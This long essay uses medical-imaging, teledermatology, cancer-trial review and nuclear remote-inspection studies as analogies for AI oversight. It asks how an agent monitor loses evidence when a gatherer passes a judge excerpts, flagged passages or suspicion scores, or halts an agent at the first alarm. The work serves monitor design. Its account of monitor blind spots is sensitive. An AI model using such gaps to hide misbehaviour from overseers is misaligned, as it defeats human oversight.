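Malpractice claims make remote reading look worse, but the comparison has a similar flaw. According to *Teleradiology Risk Depends on Context* (2026), a patient had died in 35.6% of American malpractice claims involving teleradiology, compared with 19.7% of other radiology claims. Communication failures were also more common in the teleradiology claims. Nobody matched the claims by type of scan, urgency or time of day. Remote radiologists read many scans of stroke and injury patients overnight, and these patients die more often whoever reads their scans.

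### When the operator chooses what to record

A CT scanner records every slice between two limits. The technician chooses the limits and the settings, but a tumour can appear in the images even if the technician doesn't recognise it. A remote reader therefore receives nearly everything the machine captured. In an ultrasound examination, the operator moves a probe over the body, watches a live picture and saves a few still images. Anything the operator doesn't notice may never enter the record, and a remote reader can't move the probe to look for it. A complete transcript of an AI agent's work is more like the CT scan, and ten excerpts from it are more like the saved ultrasound images, so the reassuring results for CT may not carry over to excerpts.

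*Second opinion interpretation of breast ultrasound images* (Horvat, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2018), a study by radiologists at a New York cancer centre, followed 209 patients who arrived with still images from 134 other institutions. A specialist had reviewed each set and recommended a new live scan, usually to find out whether something in the stills was a real lesion or needed a biopsy. The new scans changed the care of 68 patients (32.5%). They led to 49 extra biopsies, which found 12 cancers in 11 patients, and to the cancellation of 40 biopsies that the original reports had recommended.

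The study included only patients whose stills had not satisfied the specialist, so the 32.5% is not the share of all ultrasound stills that mislead. The comparison was also with the first hospital's report, so the figure combines the value of a live scan with the value of a specialist's opinion. Horvat and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialists' second opinions on several kinds of breast imaging changed care in 13% of patients and found additional cancers in 5%, about the same share of cancers as in the rescanned group. Expertise probably accounts for part of the benefit, but the study can't show how much.

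*Can Pre-biopsy Second-Look Breast Ultrasound Affect Clinical Management?* (2022) comes closer to separating the two. At a Beijing hospital, specialists rescanned 537 patients who were due for a biopsy, whatever the quality of their first images. They disagreed with the first assessment in 109 cases, or 20%. In 84 of these, they downgraded a suspicious mass to probably benign, and two years of follow-up showed they were right about 82. In eight more patients, they suspected a mass that the first reader had noted but thought harmless. These 92 cases look mainly like differences of interpretation, although a better view may have helped.

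The other 17 cases are better candidates for capture loss. In eight patients the specialists found a mass that the first assessment had not mentioned, and in nine they found that the disease was either more or less extensive than reported. One woman's tumour measured 1.8 centimetres on the first scan and 4.3 on the second, and the tissue that surgeons removed contained about four centimetres of cancer. The first operator had recorded an incomplete cross-section, so even a perfect reader of those images would have got the size wrong. Even if the operator's choice of images caused all 17 disagreements, that would be about 3% of patients, compared with the 20% who had some disagreement. Still, all nine patients with a revised extent had a mastectomy instead of a smaller operation.

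Patient outcomes do not always depend on who performs the scan. AuntMinnie's *Ultrasound scanning technique may not change clinical outcomes* describes a study of children with suspected appendicitis, some scanned by a radiologist and others by a sonographer, a technician who specialises in ultrasound. Leah Gilligan and colleagues found no important difference in how many children had their appendix removed, saw a surgeon or returned to hospital. This may be because the question is narrow. A sonographer looking for an inflamed appendix knows what the judge needs to see, which is much less true of someone searching a whole breast for anything suspicious.

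### Skin cancers outside the photograph

The gatherer's choice of what to send has a larger measured effect in dermatology. In *teledermatology*, a family doctor photographs a worrying spot and a dermatologist elsewhere judges it from the picture. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can also examine the rest of the skin. Aldridge, Naysmith and colleagues (2013), in *The Importance of a Full Clinical Examination*, reported the results of such examinations for 1,851 patients at two Scottish clinics. The examinations found 38 melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. Of these, 24 were the spots that had prompted the referrals. The other 14, or 37%, were elsewhere on the body, so a photograph of the referred spot would not have shown them.

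The referring doctor could probably see four of the 14 during the first examination, but sent the dermatologist the wrong spot. A gatherer who could always pick the right spot would need the judge less, but Aldridge and colleagues conclude that the referring doctors lacked the skill to choose consistently.

Studies elsewhere also found many cancers outside the referred spot, but the share varies. *Outcomes of referral to dermatology for suspicious lesions* (Viola, Tolpinrud and colleagues, 2011) reports 149 skin cancers in American veterans, 61 of them (41%) outside the referred spot. *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists* (Omara, Wen and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at 22% of 1,117 malignant lesions. Most such cancers are less dangerous than melanoma. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*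 (2026) reports 24 unexpected cancers in 201 consultations, 19 of them basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. In *Incidental lesions found in veterans referred to dermatology*, 6.9% of 17,174 patients had an unexpected malignant lesion, but only 0.5% had an unexpected melanoma.

These figures come from patients whom a dermatologist examined in person, so they show what photographs of the referred spot would have left out. Fewer cancers would often be missed in the end, because patients with a suspicious photograph usually go to the clinic, where the dermatologist can find the other cancers. In Viola's study, only 12 of the 61 unexpected cancers were in patients whose referred spot looked benign and needed no biopsy. If only those patients had stayed at home, and the clinic had examined everyone else fully, 8% of all cancers would have been missed instead of 41%. Omara and colleagues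 likewise found unexpected cancers more often in patients whose referred spot looked suspicious.

The Scottish melanoma results are less encouraging. In 10 of the 14 incidental cases, the referred spot was not malignant, so a remote dermatologist might have reassured the patient and closed the case. Some of those spots may have looked worrying enough in a photograph to prompt a visit, so 10 of the 38 melanomas is an upper estimate of how many would have been missed. It is also unclear how many of them would have become dangerous. The incidental melanomas tended to be thinner than the referred ones, though the difference could be due to chance, and six of the 14 had not yet grown into deeper skin.

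A gatherer with training and permission to look further can recover some of the loss. Jones and Oakley (2021), in *Are We Missing Something?*, studied a New Zealand clinic where nurses take photographs for a remote dermatologist. The nurses photographed additional spots in 78 of 400 patients, and the dermatologist judged 73% of those spots malignant. Doctors referred only about 2% of the photographed spots again, and the diagnosis changed for at most 1%. A remote judge can thus be accurate about everything they are sent and still miss a cancer that was not photographed.

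### Local and central readers in cancer trials

Cancer trials, by contrast, divide the work to get an independent reading of the scans. Many measure *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. The doctors treating the patient read the scans first, but they may know who is receiving the new drug, or guess from side effects even in a blinded trial. Sponsors therefore often send copies to central readers who know neither the patient nor the treatment. They withhold this context deliberately because it could bias the readers as well as help them.

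*Setting the standard* (2026) compares the two readings for 20,908 cases in 39 trials and finds that they disagree about progression in 17.7% of cases, ranging from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer. The rate was almost the same in blinded trials (17.6%) as in trials where doctors knew the treatment (17.8%), which suggests that knowing the treatment is not the main cause. Missing information may not be the cause either, since experienced radiologists who reread the same abdominal scans also disagree often, and a small difference in measurement can move a tumour near the threshold across it.

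Disagreement between local and central readers may barely change a trial's conclusion. In ICON6, an ovarian cancer trial, central readers rejected 21 progressions that local doctors had declared and added three. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that the evidence for a treatment effect became slightly weaker but remained very strong. The corrections were spread fairly evenly between the arms, with a progression removed for 7% of patients in one and 8% in the other. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* cites an analysis of seven large randomised trials in which local and central readings did not differ significantly on progression or the drug's effect, though a later study found some variation.

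Errors that affect both arms of a trial equally tend to cancel when researchers compare the arms. They don't cancel when there is only one arm, and the second of those papers finds that local doctors in uncontrolled trials report too many shrinking tumours. Similarly, in AI oversight, if a packet loses the same evidence about two AI agents, a judge may still rank them correctly but badly misjudge how often either one misbehaves.

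Central reading can be done largely without looking at the scans. In INTEGRATE, a trial in stomach and oesophageal cancer, a team of three first checked the local doctors' dates of progression against written reports or sheets of tumour measurements. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes how they requested more reports when something was unclear, then questioned the local doctors, and looked at the images only if questions remained. This saves a lot of work, but further checks start only when the paperwork looks incomplete or inconsistent, so a new tumour that the local reader overlooked would not prompt them. To guard against this, independent radiologists separately read the full scans of the first patient at each of 18 sites.

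Better copies of the scans also can't help when the scan a central reader needs was never taken. In many trials, scanning stops once the local doctor declares progression, because the patient then leaves the trial treatment. A central reader can still decide from the existing scans that progression came earlier than the local doctor thought, but has no later scans that could show it came later.

The usual statistical method *censors* such patients, counting them as free of progression up to their last scan and assuming that afterwards they would have fared like the patients who stayed. That assumption is doubtful for people whose own doctors have just decided that their tumours are growing.

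In an invented example, 100 patients are due for scans at months 2, 4 and 6, and none has progressed by month 2. At month 4, local doctors declare progression in 40. The central readers agree about 30 and think the other 10 fall just short of the threshold, but all 40 stop having scans. Of the 60 who continue, 12 progress at month 6, and everyone agrees about those. If the 10 disputed patients had been scanned again, 8 would also have crossed the threshold.

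| Basis of the estimate | Free of progression at month 6 |
|---|---|
| Central standard, if scanning had continued | 50% |
| Central reading of the scans that exist | 56% |
| Local reading | 48% |

The central estimate is too high because the method assumes that the 10 patients would have progressed at the same 20% rate as the 60 who stayed, so it predicts two progressions among them instead of eight. The local doctors were wrong to declare progression in those 10 at month 4, but their estimate for month 6 is closer to the truth.

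If the same thing happens in both arms, the comparison between treatments may still be valid. But suppose it happens only among patients on the old drug, because doctors who know the treatment give up on it sooner. Suppose the new drug truly keeps 56% of patients free of progression at month 6, and both readers agree about all of them. The real advantage is six percentage points, but the local readings show eight and the central readings show none. Central review would have removed the local doctors' bias from each reading, but not its effect on which scans exist.

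An AI monitoring system has the same problem if it halts an agent at the gatherer's first alarm, because the judge cannot see what the agent would have done next. A trial can reduce the problem by continuing scans until the central reader confirms progression. This works best if the patient also stays on the same treatment, because scans taken after a switch partly reflect the new drug.

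## Reading experiments that withhold or supply context

Researchers can isolate the effect of a patient's history by giving the same radiologists the same images twice, once with the history and once without it, usually weeks or months apart. Any difference that practice and ordinary inconsistency don't explain should come from the history. In most of these experiments, the history made radiologists more accurate, often by 3 to 10 percentage points, but a misleading history could make them less accurate.

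In *Chest radiograph interpretation*, six radiologists at two American children's hospitals first read 110 chest X-rays with no clinical information. Six months later, they read them again with the child's age and sex, the reason for the X-ray, the relevant history and the results of the physical examination. Ten of the films were duplicates, so the study could check how often a radiologist read the same film differently.

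*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used this kind of design, and concluded that clinical information improves accuracy, although the median study scored only 4 out of 9 for quality. Another review, by Kehn Yapp and colleagues, found that clinical history improved performance in 15 of 22 studies, according to Radiology Business.

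### How much context helps

Two experiments in Castillo's review tested the value of knowing exactly where a patient feels pain. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) used X-rays of injured limbs and replaced vague descriptions such as "injured hand" with the precise site. Sarwar and colleagues (2014) gave readers of foot X-rays a drawing that marked the pain. Other researchers supplied more general information. Song, Song and colleagues (*Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, 1992) tested how the patient's history affected the interpretation of a mixture of X-rays. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, 2022) supplied the request for a cancer patient's CT scan with any suspected diagnosis removed. Brady (*Radiology reporting*, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five radiologists read the same images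 five months apart.

| Experiment | Measure | Less context | More context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickett and colleagues | Correct readings | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Sarwar and colleagues | Correct readings | 79% | 82% |
| Schön and colleagues | Correct about the main tumour | 77% | 87% |
| Tudor | Accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| Song and colleagues | Area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The *area under the curve* is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Rickett's eight-point gain is 28 more correct readings out of 350, and all seven readers missed fewer injuries. Brady suggests that the impact of missing information may be overestimated, and Tudor's three-point gain supports that view better than the larger gains do.

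Schön and colleagues included only tumours that were clearly visible on the scan, but their three radiologists still missed 27% of them without the history and 17% with it. In 60 readings of scans without a tumour, false alarms fell from five to one with the history, though this could be chance. The resident, who had one year's experience, improved most, from detecting 70% of tumours to detecting 86%. The two senior radiologists improved by six or seven points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Song and colleagues similarly advise beginners in particular to obtain the history. This fits Agrawal's suggestion that experienced emergency radiologists need little of it.

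When the same three radiologists looked for cancer in the lymph nodes, the history raised their detection rate from 42% to 56%, though this could again be chance. They also agreed with each other less. The resident found many more of the affected nodes with the history, while the most experienced reader found no more than before. The discrepancy rate can therefore rise while judgement improves, if context helps some readers more than others.

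The order of the readings may inflate these gains. Song, Schön and their colleagues always withheld the history the first time and supplied it the second, so any benefit from practice or from remembering the images counted in favour of the history. A group of readers who saw the images twice without any history would show how large that benefit is. Yapp and colleagues want future studies to balance the order and allow for memory, according to Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists' diagnostic performance?*

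Rickett and Sarwar used subtle injuries, for which a clue about location is most likely to help. Many injuries in everyday work are obvious, so the average gain there would probably be smaller. Readers who know they are being tested may also search more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift, which could hide some of the benefit of context. Each experiment had three to eight readers, so the results also depend heavily on who took part.

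### When context makes no measurable difference

In one of the larger experiments in Castillo's review, Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) gave five readers 247 chest X-rays with and without a general history. The history made no significant difference to how well they detected lung nodules, collapsed lungs or disease of the lung tissue, and it added about 6.5 seconds to each reading. A general history may give readers too little information about where to look for a small nodule. In a smaller experiment from 1988, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions but not simple nodules.

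Storjohann and colleagues report that Millet and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy when radiologists read abdominal CT scans without clinical information. In *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features*, three experienced radiologists tried to distinguish benign from malignant uterine tumours on CT, and clinical data did not significantly improve their accuracy. However, two of the three did slightly better with the data, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as Song's.

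An experiment can also find no effect because the readers already have the most useful context. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) asked six readers to look for early signs of stroke on 45 head scans, first without knowing which side of the body was weak and then, 30 minutes later, with that information. Knowing the side made no significant difference. But the readers knew from the start that the scans came from stroke patients, and they could probably remember many of the images from the first reading.

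Context should help most when the images are ambiguous. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared hospital reports with the patients' final diagnoses. On CT, radiologists were right about stroke in 59% of cases when the scan request mentioned a stroke and in 47% when it did not. On MRI, which shows early strokes much more clearly, they detected about 95% of strokes either way. The study was observational, so patients whose doctors suspected a stroke may have had larger strokes that were easier to see on CT. Still, the difference between CT and MRI suggests that better evidence can make up for missing context.

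### When the reader receives the history

In *Influence of clinical history on perception of abnormalities in pediatric radiographs* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1994), nine readers saw 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens three times, at four-month intervals. They received the clinical history before looking at the film, after looking at it, or not at all, but they always knew the child's age and sex.

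| When readers received the history | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Before viewing | 0.745 |
| After viewing | 0.693 |
| Not at all | 0.675 |

Giving the history before viewing was significantly better than giving it afterwards or not at all. The small difference between the last two could be due to chance, although the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from giving the history afterwards.

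History helps readers more when they have it early, which suggests that it guides their search. Its timing should matter little if it mainly helped them interpret things they had already noticed. A reader who learns only afterwards that a child has swallowed a coin may never have looked closely at the right part of the film. Alternatively, readers may be reluctant to revise a verdict they have already given. Either explanation suggests that supplying context late is a poor remedy for context loss unless the judge searches the evidence again.

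Researchers studying mammograms recommended the opposite order, with radiologists examining the film and forming a preliminary conclusion before reading the history. University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) reports that an alarming history led radiologists to order extra tests for women who did not have cancer. The researchers still wanted the history available because it helps a radiologist decide which additional views to take, especially if the woman has a lump or other symptoms.

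Reading the history first should reduce missed findings, while delaying it should reduce false alarms. In breast screening, nearly all the women are healthy, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate leads to many unnecessary tests. For a child brought to hospital with a specific complaint, a missed finding may matter more. A radiologist could also record a first impression, read the history and then search the film again. That would show how much the history changed the verdict, but Berbaum's results suggest that the second search might miss some findings that a first search informed by the history would have caught.

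### False and suggestive histories

Histories can be wrong as well as incomplete. In Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), two radiologists reported on each of 50 CT scans, knowing only the patient's name, age and sex. They then saw the original requests and changed 19 of their 100 reports. Castillo and colleagues say the report became more accurate in 10 cases. In five cases, however, the request contained incorrect information, and in three of these the report became less accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate how often a wrong request misleads a radiologist, but they show that real requests can mislead, as can histories that researchers invent.

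Doubilet and Herman (1981) used seven chest X-rays with eight subtle abnormalities. Readers detected 38% of the abnormalities when the clinical history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. They also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, and the history had suggested all nine. The 46-point gain probably exaggerates the value of context, because an unrelated history may have drawn attention away from the abnormality. Readers with no history might have detected more than 38%.

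In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) attached false histories to some ambiguous X-rays of children. Radiologists reported significantly more signs of bronchiolitis, a lung infection, when a normal but ambiguous film came with a false history of the disease. When a child did have bronchiolitis, a false history of good health did not significantly change the number of signs they reported. Overall performance fell slightly, yet Castillo and colleagues list the experiment among those that showed an improvement, so their summary is a little too favourable.

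Wrong suggestions don't always have this effect. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), correct suggestions helped readers detect abnormalities, and plausible but incorrect ones produced very few false alarms. Castillo and colleagues left this experiment out of their synthesis because of weaknesses in its design. The films may also explain the difference, because those in Babcook's study were hard to classify even without a misleading history.

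A reader who reports more disease after an alarming history may be judging correctly. If the history is true and makes disease more likely, even an ideal judge would accept weaker evidence from the image. A reader is biased if they give the history more weight than it deserves or see signs in the image that are not there. To measure this bias, researchers need to know how strongly the history predicts disease in ordinary patients. In a test that assigns false histories, the history doesn't predict disease the way it does in those patients.

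Even when a radiologist uses the history correctly, someone who combines the evidence later may count it twice. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The history multiplies the odds by four and the scan multiplies them by three, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who knows the history reports this figure. If the referring doctor assumes the figure reflects only the scan and multiplies by four again for the history, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. An AI judge could make the same mistake with a gatherer's suspicion score, unless the packet states what background the score already includes.

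Some types of context may bias readers more than others. In Sarwar's experiment, a drawing of where the foot hurt raised the detection rate from 67% to 73%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 6 or 7%. Schön and colleagues removed suspected diagnoses and saw no rise in false alarms about the main tumour. In the experiments by Doubilet and Babcook, the histories suggested a conclusion, and the false alarms matched it. This pattern favours telling a judge where to look and what happened before, and being more careful about passing on what the sender suspects. But none of these experiments compared the two types of context on the same images, and a wrong location could also mislead.

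Test collections with a high share of abnormal films can make context look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose context raises the detection rate by eight percentage points and the false-alarm rate by one. Among 1,000 films, half of them abnormal, readers would find 40 more abnormalities and raise five more false alarms. If only 50 of the films were abnormal, they would find four more abnormalities and raise about 10 more false alarms. Half of Song's cases were abnormal, as were about three-quarters of Schön's. Where abnormal cases are rare, as they often are in screening, the same context could add more false alarms than detections. It might still be worth supplying if a missed case is much more harmful than a false alarm.

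### Findings nobody asked about

Radiologists also decide what to pass on, and a question can change that decision. Cohen and Ellett (2012) examined reports on X-rays of children with feeding tubes, which can do harm if the tip is in the wrong place. The reports gave the tip's position in 134 of 141 cases (95%) when the request included a question about the tube, but in only four of 13 (31%) when it did not.

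Aubin and colleagues (2010) studied 79 MRI scans of the neck, which also show the arteries that run through the vertebrae to the brain. An unusual course of these arteries matters to a surgeon operating nearby. The six readers never described such anomalies when the request gave only the patient's symptoms, but always did when it asked them to describe the arteries and defined an anomaly. They did so partly because they were asked to, but it is still striking that they described none without that request, since the images showed the arteries either way.

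When a radiologist's report omits a finding, the surgeon can't tell whether the radiologist overlooked it or thought it unimportant. The surgeon also can't assume that the arteries are normal because the report doesn't mention them. Here the radiologist is the gatherer and the surgeon is the judge, so the omission is a selection loss. A single question would have prevented it, but only if somebody had known in advance what to ask. A form with a fixed list of structures could prompt radiologists to check the expected ones, but it would not cover unexpected findings.

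Better requests can also improve whole reports. Qureishi and colleagues (2014) compared reports on CT scans of the bone around the ear before and after their department introduced guidelines for requests. The share of reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. Castillo and colleagues gave this study their highest quality score, 7 out of 9, but it measured how useful the reports were, not whether they were correct.

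### What requests leave out

Requests often lack the context that these experiments supply. Jimah (2021), in *Audit of Radiology Request Form for Completion and Usefulness of Clinical History*, reviewed 500 forms at a teaching hospital in Ghana. None was complete, and none gave details of earlier examinations. One in five gave no history or one that did not help with the diagnosis. None gave the referring doctor's contact details, so the radiologist could not easily ask for more. *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm* found that 33% of requests at a Moroccan hospital gave no diagnostic purpose and 65% did not mention earlier imaging.

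Information can also be lost after the doctor writes it down. In *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information*, only 60% of the entries in a radiology computer system matched the history and reason for the scan on the original order. The share rose to 81% after an effort to improve copying. A radiologist who read only the system's version would not know that the doctor had supplied more.

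Ronilda Lacson and colleagues compared 315 requests for spine and abdominal scans with the doctors' notes. Radiology Business' *Compared with clinician notes, EHR-based imaging orders are incomplete* reports that 81% of the requests were incomplete and 42% conflicted with the notes. Four radiologists judged that these problems could affect the interpretation in 43% of cases, though Castillo and colleagues at one point present this figure as the share of reports that did change.

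Estimates of serious harm are lower. *Adverse Implications of Decoupling Teleradiology from the Electronic Medical Record* (Franczak, Mark and colleagues, 2012) compared emergency doctors' requests for 2,000 head scans with the patients' full records. The contents differed in about half the cases. On average, three specialists thought the missing data "very likely" to harm the interpretation and treatment of 9% of patients. The full study, *In emergency departments, radiologists' access to EHRs may influence interpretations* (Franczak, Klein and colleagues, 2014), counted only cases where at least two of the three agreed, which reduced the figure to 6.1%. Both figures are based on opinions about likely errors, and they are compatible with the equal correction rates in Greifswald, where the final readers of remote scans lacked the same context.

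Franczak's team argued that emergency doctors can't anticipate everything a radiologist will need, so radiologists should have access to the full record. But *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?* notes that radiologists usually lack the time to extract the relevant facts from such a large record.

An easier remedy is to get the missing context from the last person who sees the patient. Maizlin and Somers (2019) had imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, add notes about a patient's symptoms and when they began. Radiologists rated the notes important in 173 of 250 cases (69.2%), and more often for X-rays than for ultrasound. However, a note can seem important without changing the diagnosis, and the study did not measure whether the notes made readings more accurate.

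Doshi and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring the benefit. They asked patients to complete a questionnaire about their pain and previous operations. Two radiologists read 100 abdominal CT scans with the ordinary request, then read them again six weeks later with the questionnaire added. On the second reading, one radiologist identified a cause of the pain in seven more cases and the other in four more. Both were also more confident, but being more confident or finding a cause more often doesn't prove that their diagnoses were right.

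## Controlled tests of engineers inspecting from video and photographs

Engineers can test an inspection method on faults they have made themselves, so they know the right answers, whereas researchers in radiology often have to use another radiologist's reading as the reference standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* tested how well inspectors found known cracks in plates they could see only on video. In the last round, a second analyst reviewed each inspector's recording and findings. The reviews removed a good share of the false alarms but did not increase the number of real cracks the teams found.

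Nuclear plants use underwater cameras to inspect the inside of a reactor vessel. Camera inspection is quicker and cheaper than ultrasonic testing and exposes workers to less radiation, so the industry wanted to use it in place of some ultrasonic examinations. It was unclear how reliably inspectors could find cracks this way. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran a small pilot and two larger blind tests, called Phase II and Phase III, with the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. Five teams from companies that inspect reactors took part in each larger test.

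### Cracks that were visible in the video

Phase II used 44 plates about 25 centimetres across, 29 of steel and 15 of ceramic, with 85 cracks in total. Each plate had a real or imitation weld across the middle, and many also had harmless scratches or grinding marks. An inspector had 20 minutes for each plate and watched the live picture while an operator moved the camera. The inspector could change the viewing angle, the magnification and the camera's own lights, but could not replay the recording or ask a colleague for advice.

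| Team | Cracks found in steel | Scratched areas of steel wrongly called cracked | Clean areas of steel wrongly called cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| B | 69% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 64% | 12% | 6% |
| D | 62% | 9% | 2% |
| E | 15% | 0% | 2% |

On average, teams detected 58% of the cracks in steel, or 68% if team E is excluded. NRC could not explain team E's result and warns against treating it as typical. The team may have wanted stronger evidence before reporting a crack, which would fit its lack of false alarms on scratched steel. On ceramic, four teams found every crack and team E found 83%, but those cracks were laser-cut notches, and in the pilot, notches seemed easier to see than real cracks.

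Many of the misses in steel occurred even though the camera had captured the crack. When the researchers went back to the recordings, they could clearly see several cracks that the teams had not reported. In several cases the inspector had stopped at the mark, looked at it from different angles, changed the lighting and then wrongly decided that it was not a crack.

A crack's width affected detection more than its length did, presumably because a wider gap looks darker against the metal. In Phase III, teams detected about 80% of cracks that were 25 micrometres wide, about a third the width of a human hair. But safety calculations depend on a crack's length and depth, so a long, narrow crack can be dangerous and easy to miss. In Phase II, every team missed two very large cracks that ran along the edge of a weld.

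US engineering rules require a remote visual examination to show the same capabilities as a direct one. In both larger tests, the teams checked their equipment by reading lower-case letters no more than 1.1 millimetres high through the camera. This is a sensible check of picture quality, but it doesn't test whether an inspector will mistake a crack for a scratch. Similarly, confirming that every excerpt in an AI judge's packet is complete and readable wouldn't test whether the judge will misinterpret the evidence.

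Some teams found a crack but recorded the wrong position. The researchers found 28 such errors in Phase II, and NRC puts the average at about 3% of reported locations. That average appears to exclude one team's results on ceramic, where about 17 of 30 positions were wrong. Including them would raise the overall rate to nearly 9%, based on the separate teams' rates. The study was not designed to measure these errors, and an unfamiliar data sheet may have caused some of them.

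The researchers corrected the positions before they scored the teams, so the detection rates don't include these errors. In a real plant, a repair crew with the wrong position might examine sound metal and conclude that there was no crack. NRC and its partners expected the several rounds of review in a real inspection to catch such mistakes, but they did not test this. They also credited teams with finding a crack when the reported mark could have been the scratch beside it, which may have made the detection rates slightly too high.

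### What the second analyst changed

Phase III used 43 steel plates with 75 cracks that counted towards the score. Each of the five teams now had two analysts, who worked in this order:

1. The primary analyst watched the live video and listed the position of each suspicious mark. The primary labelled each one as a crack, not a crack, or in need of re-inspection.
2. The secondary analyst, ideally the more highly qualified of the two, received the recording and the primary's list. The secondary had to review all the video and could reject marks or add new ones, but could not question the primary.
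3. The secondary could ask for up to 20 marks or areas to be inspected again. The plate went back into the tank, and the two analysts could now discuss it while they watched the live picture.
4. The secondary gave the final verdict.

The primary was therefore the gatherer, though they also gave opinions, and the secondary was the judge. The packet was unusually full because it contained the whole recording as well as the primary's findings.

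With five teams and 75 cracks, there were 375 chances to find a crack. The primaries listed a mark in 298 of these cases (79%) and called it a crack in 290 (77%). After the review, the number called cracks was still 290.

NRC also tracked what happened to each mark. This count differs slightly from the one above because it is based on individual marks instead of areas of metal.

| What was really there | Marks the primary listed | Marks the primary called cracks | Marks called cracks after review |
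|---|---|---|---|
| A crack | 287 | 279 | 279 |
| A scratch or other surface feature | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| Clean metal | 36 | 29 | 18 |

The final verdicts kept 279 of the 287 real cracks on the primaries' lists and rejected 18 of the 36 marks on clean metal. NRC concludes that the procedure halved false alarms while losing about 3% of the detections. But the baseline for both figures is everything the primaries wrote down, including marks they had already rejected or were unsure about.

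A fairer test of the reviewers compares their decisions with what the primaries called cracks. By that measure, the review did not change the number of real cracks detected. The secondaries wrongly rejected six real cracks but restored six others, five that the primaries had rejected and one that they had marked for re-inspection. False alarms fell from 53 to 34 (36%). When counted by area, they fell from 86 to 65 (24%), again with no change in the number of cracks found.

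The share of crack calls that were correct rose from 84% to 89%. This reflected an improvement in the secondaries' judgement. If they had simply demanded stronger evidence for every mark, they would probably have rejected some real cracks along with the false alarms. The improvement did not help in the 77 cases in which the primary had listed no mark at the crack.

The detection rate was much higher than in Phase II. The second analyst can't have caused the rise, because the primary analysts had listed 79% of the cracks before anyone reviewed their work. They had practised on sample plates with known answers and could use extra lights. The researchers had also stopped scoring some very small cracks and many of those along weld edges, which they considered unrealistic. NRC says its results appear to agree with other studies in which several inspectors were more reliable than one. Its own figures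 support this for false alarms but not for missed cracks.

### Why review did not recover the missed cracks

The secondaries had a recording and were allowed to add any cracks they found in it. NRC did not test why they recovered so few, but the procedure suggests several reasons.

Checking a listed mark was much easier than finding an unlisted one. The data sheet gave each mark's position and when it appeared in the video, so the secondary could go straight to it. To find a crack the primary had missed, the secondary had to search the entire recording, which could last 14 hours for the 43 plates. A tired or hurried reviewer would probably put more effort into checking the listed marks than searching for missed cracks.

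The recordings probably also contained better evidence about the marks on the list than about those left off it. A primary who suspected a crack could zoom in, move the light and view it from another angle, and the recording captured all of this. If the primary noticed nothing, the camera may have passed over the crack only once, from a single angle. The secondary could not change that view, so even a complete recording depended on what the primary had found interesting.

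The rules also made it harder to add a crack than to reject one. A secondary could reject a mark after watching the recording, but had to confirm any new crack on live video, which used one of the team's 20 re-inspections. After those ran out, the secondary could report a new crack only as "potential".

Two analysts with similar training may make the same mistake. All five teams, each with a primary and a secondary analyst, missed the same two cracks, which were about three centimetres long but had very narrow openings. The secondaries also knew the primaries' opinions, which may have made them less likely to disagree. Cracks along the edge of a weld, where shadows can hide them, remained difficult. The teams found an average of 60% of these, compared with 83% of other cracks that ran in the same direction as the weld.

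A further experiment could separate some of these explanations by having secondaries search the recording before they see the list. Any extra cracks they found would suggest that the list had narrowed their search or influenced their opinions. If they still found none, the recording or a shared misreading would be a more likely cause. The same comparison would be useful in AI oversight, where a judge may receive a full transcript and another agent's list of suspicious passages. The transcript may add little if the judge reads only the passages on the list.

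The study also can't show how the primaries would have behaved without a second analyst. Knowing that someone would check their work could have made them more careful. Or they might have listed more doubtful marks, expecting the secondary to remove the mistakes. If so, some of the false alarms that the review removed would not have occurred without it.

### Re-inspection and the quality of the recording

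The right to re-inspect only partly remedied follow-up loss. Each team's primary had listed about 70 marks on average, so the secondary could ask for another look at fewer than a third of them. The researchers set this limit to keep the tests on schedule. Some marks that the primaries wanted to see again were never re-inspected and stayed unresolved.

The secondaries gave final verdicts on eight marks that the primaries had labelled for re-inspection, and six were right. They wrongly rejected one crack and accepted one mark on clean metal. Eight cases are too few to show how much re-inspection helps, and there is no comparison group because every team had the same access to it. NRC nevertheless thinks that a second analyst has limited potential to raise detection, given that re-inspection was available. This may well be true of the procedure it tested. Allowing more re-inspections might help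 with doubtful marks, but not with a crack that neither analyst has noticed.

A recording might also be less clear than the live picture, because cameras in this kind of work usually save compressed video, which discards some detail. In the pilot, the recordings looked worse, especially for ceramic plates, which have little surface texture and whose images the software seemed to compress more heavily.

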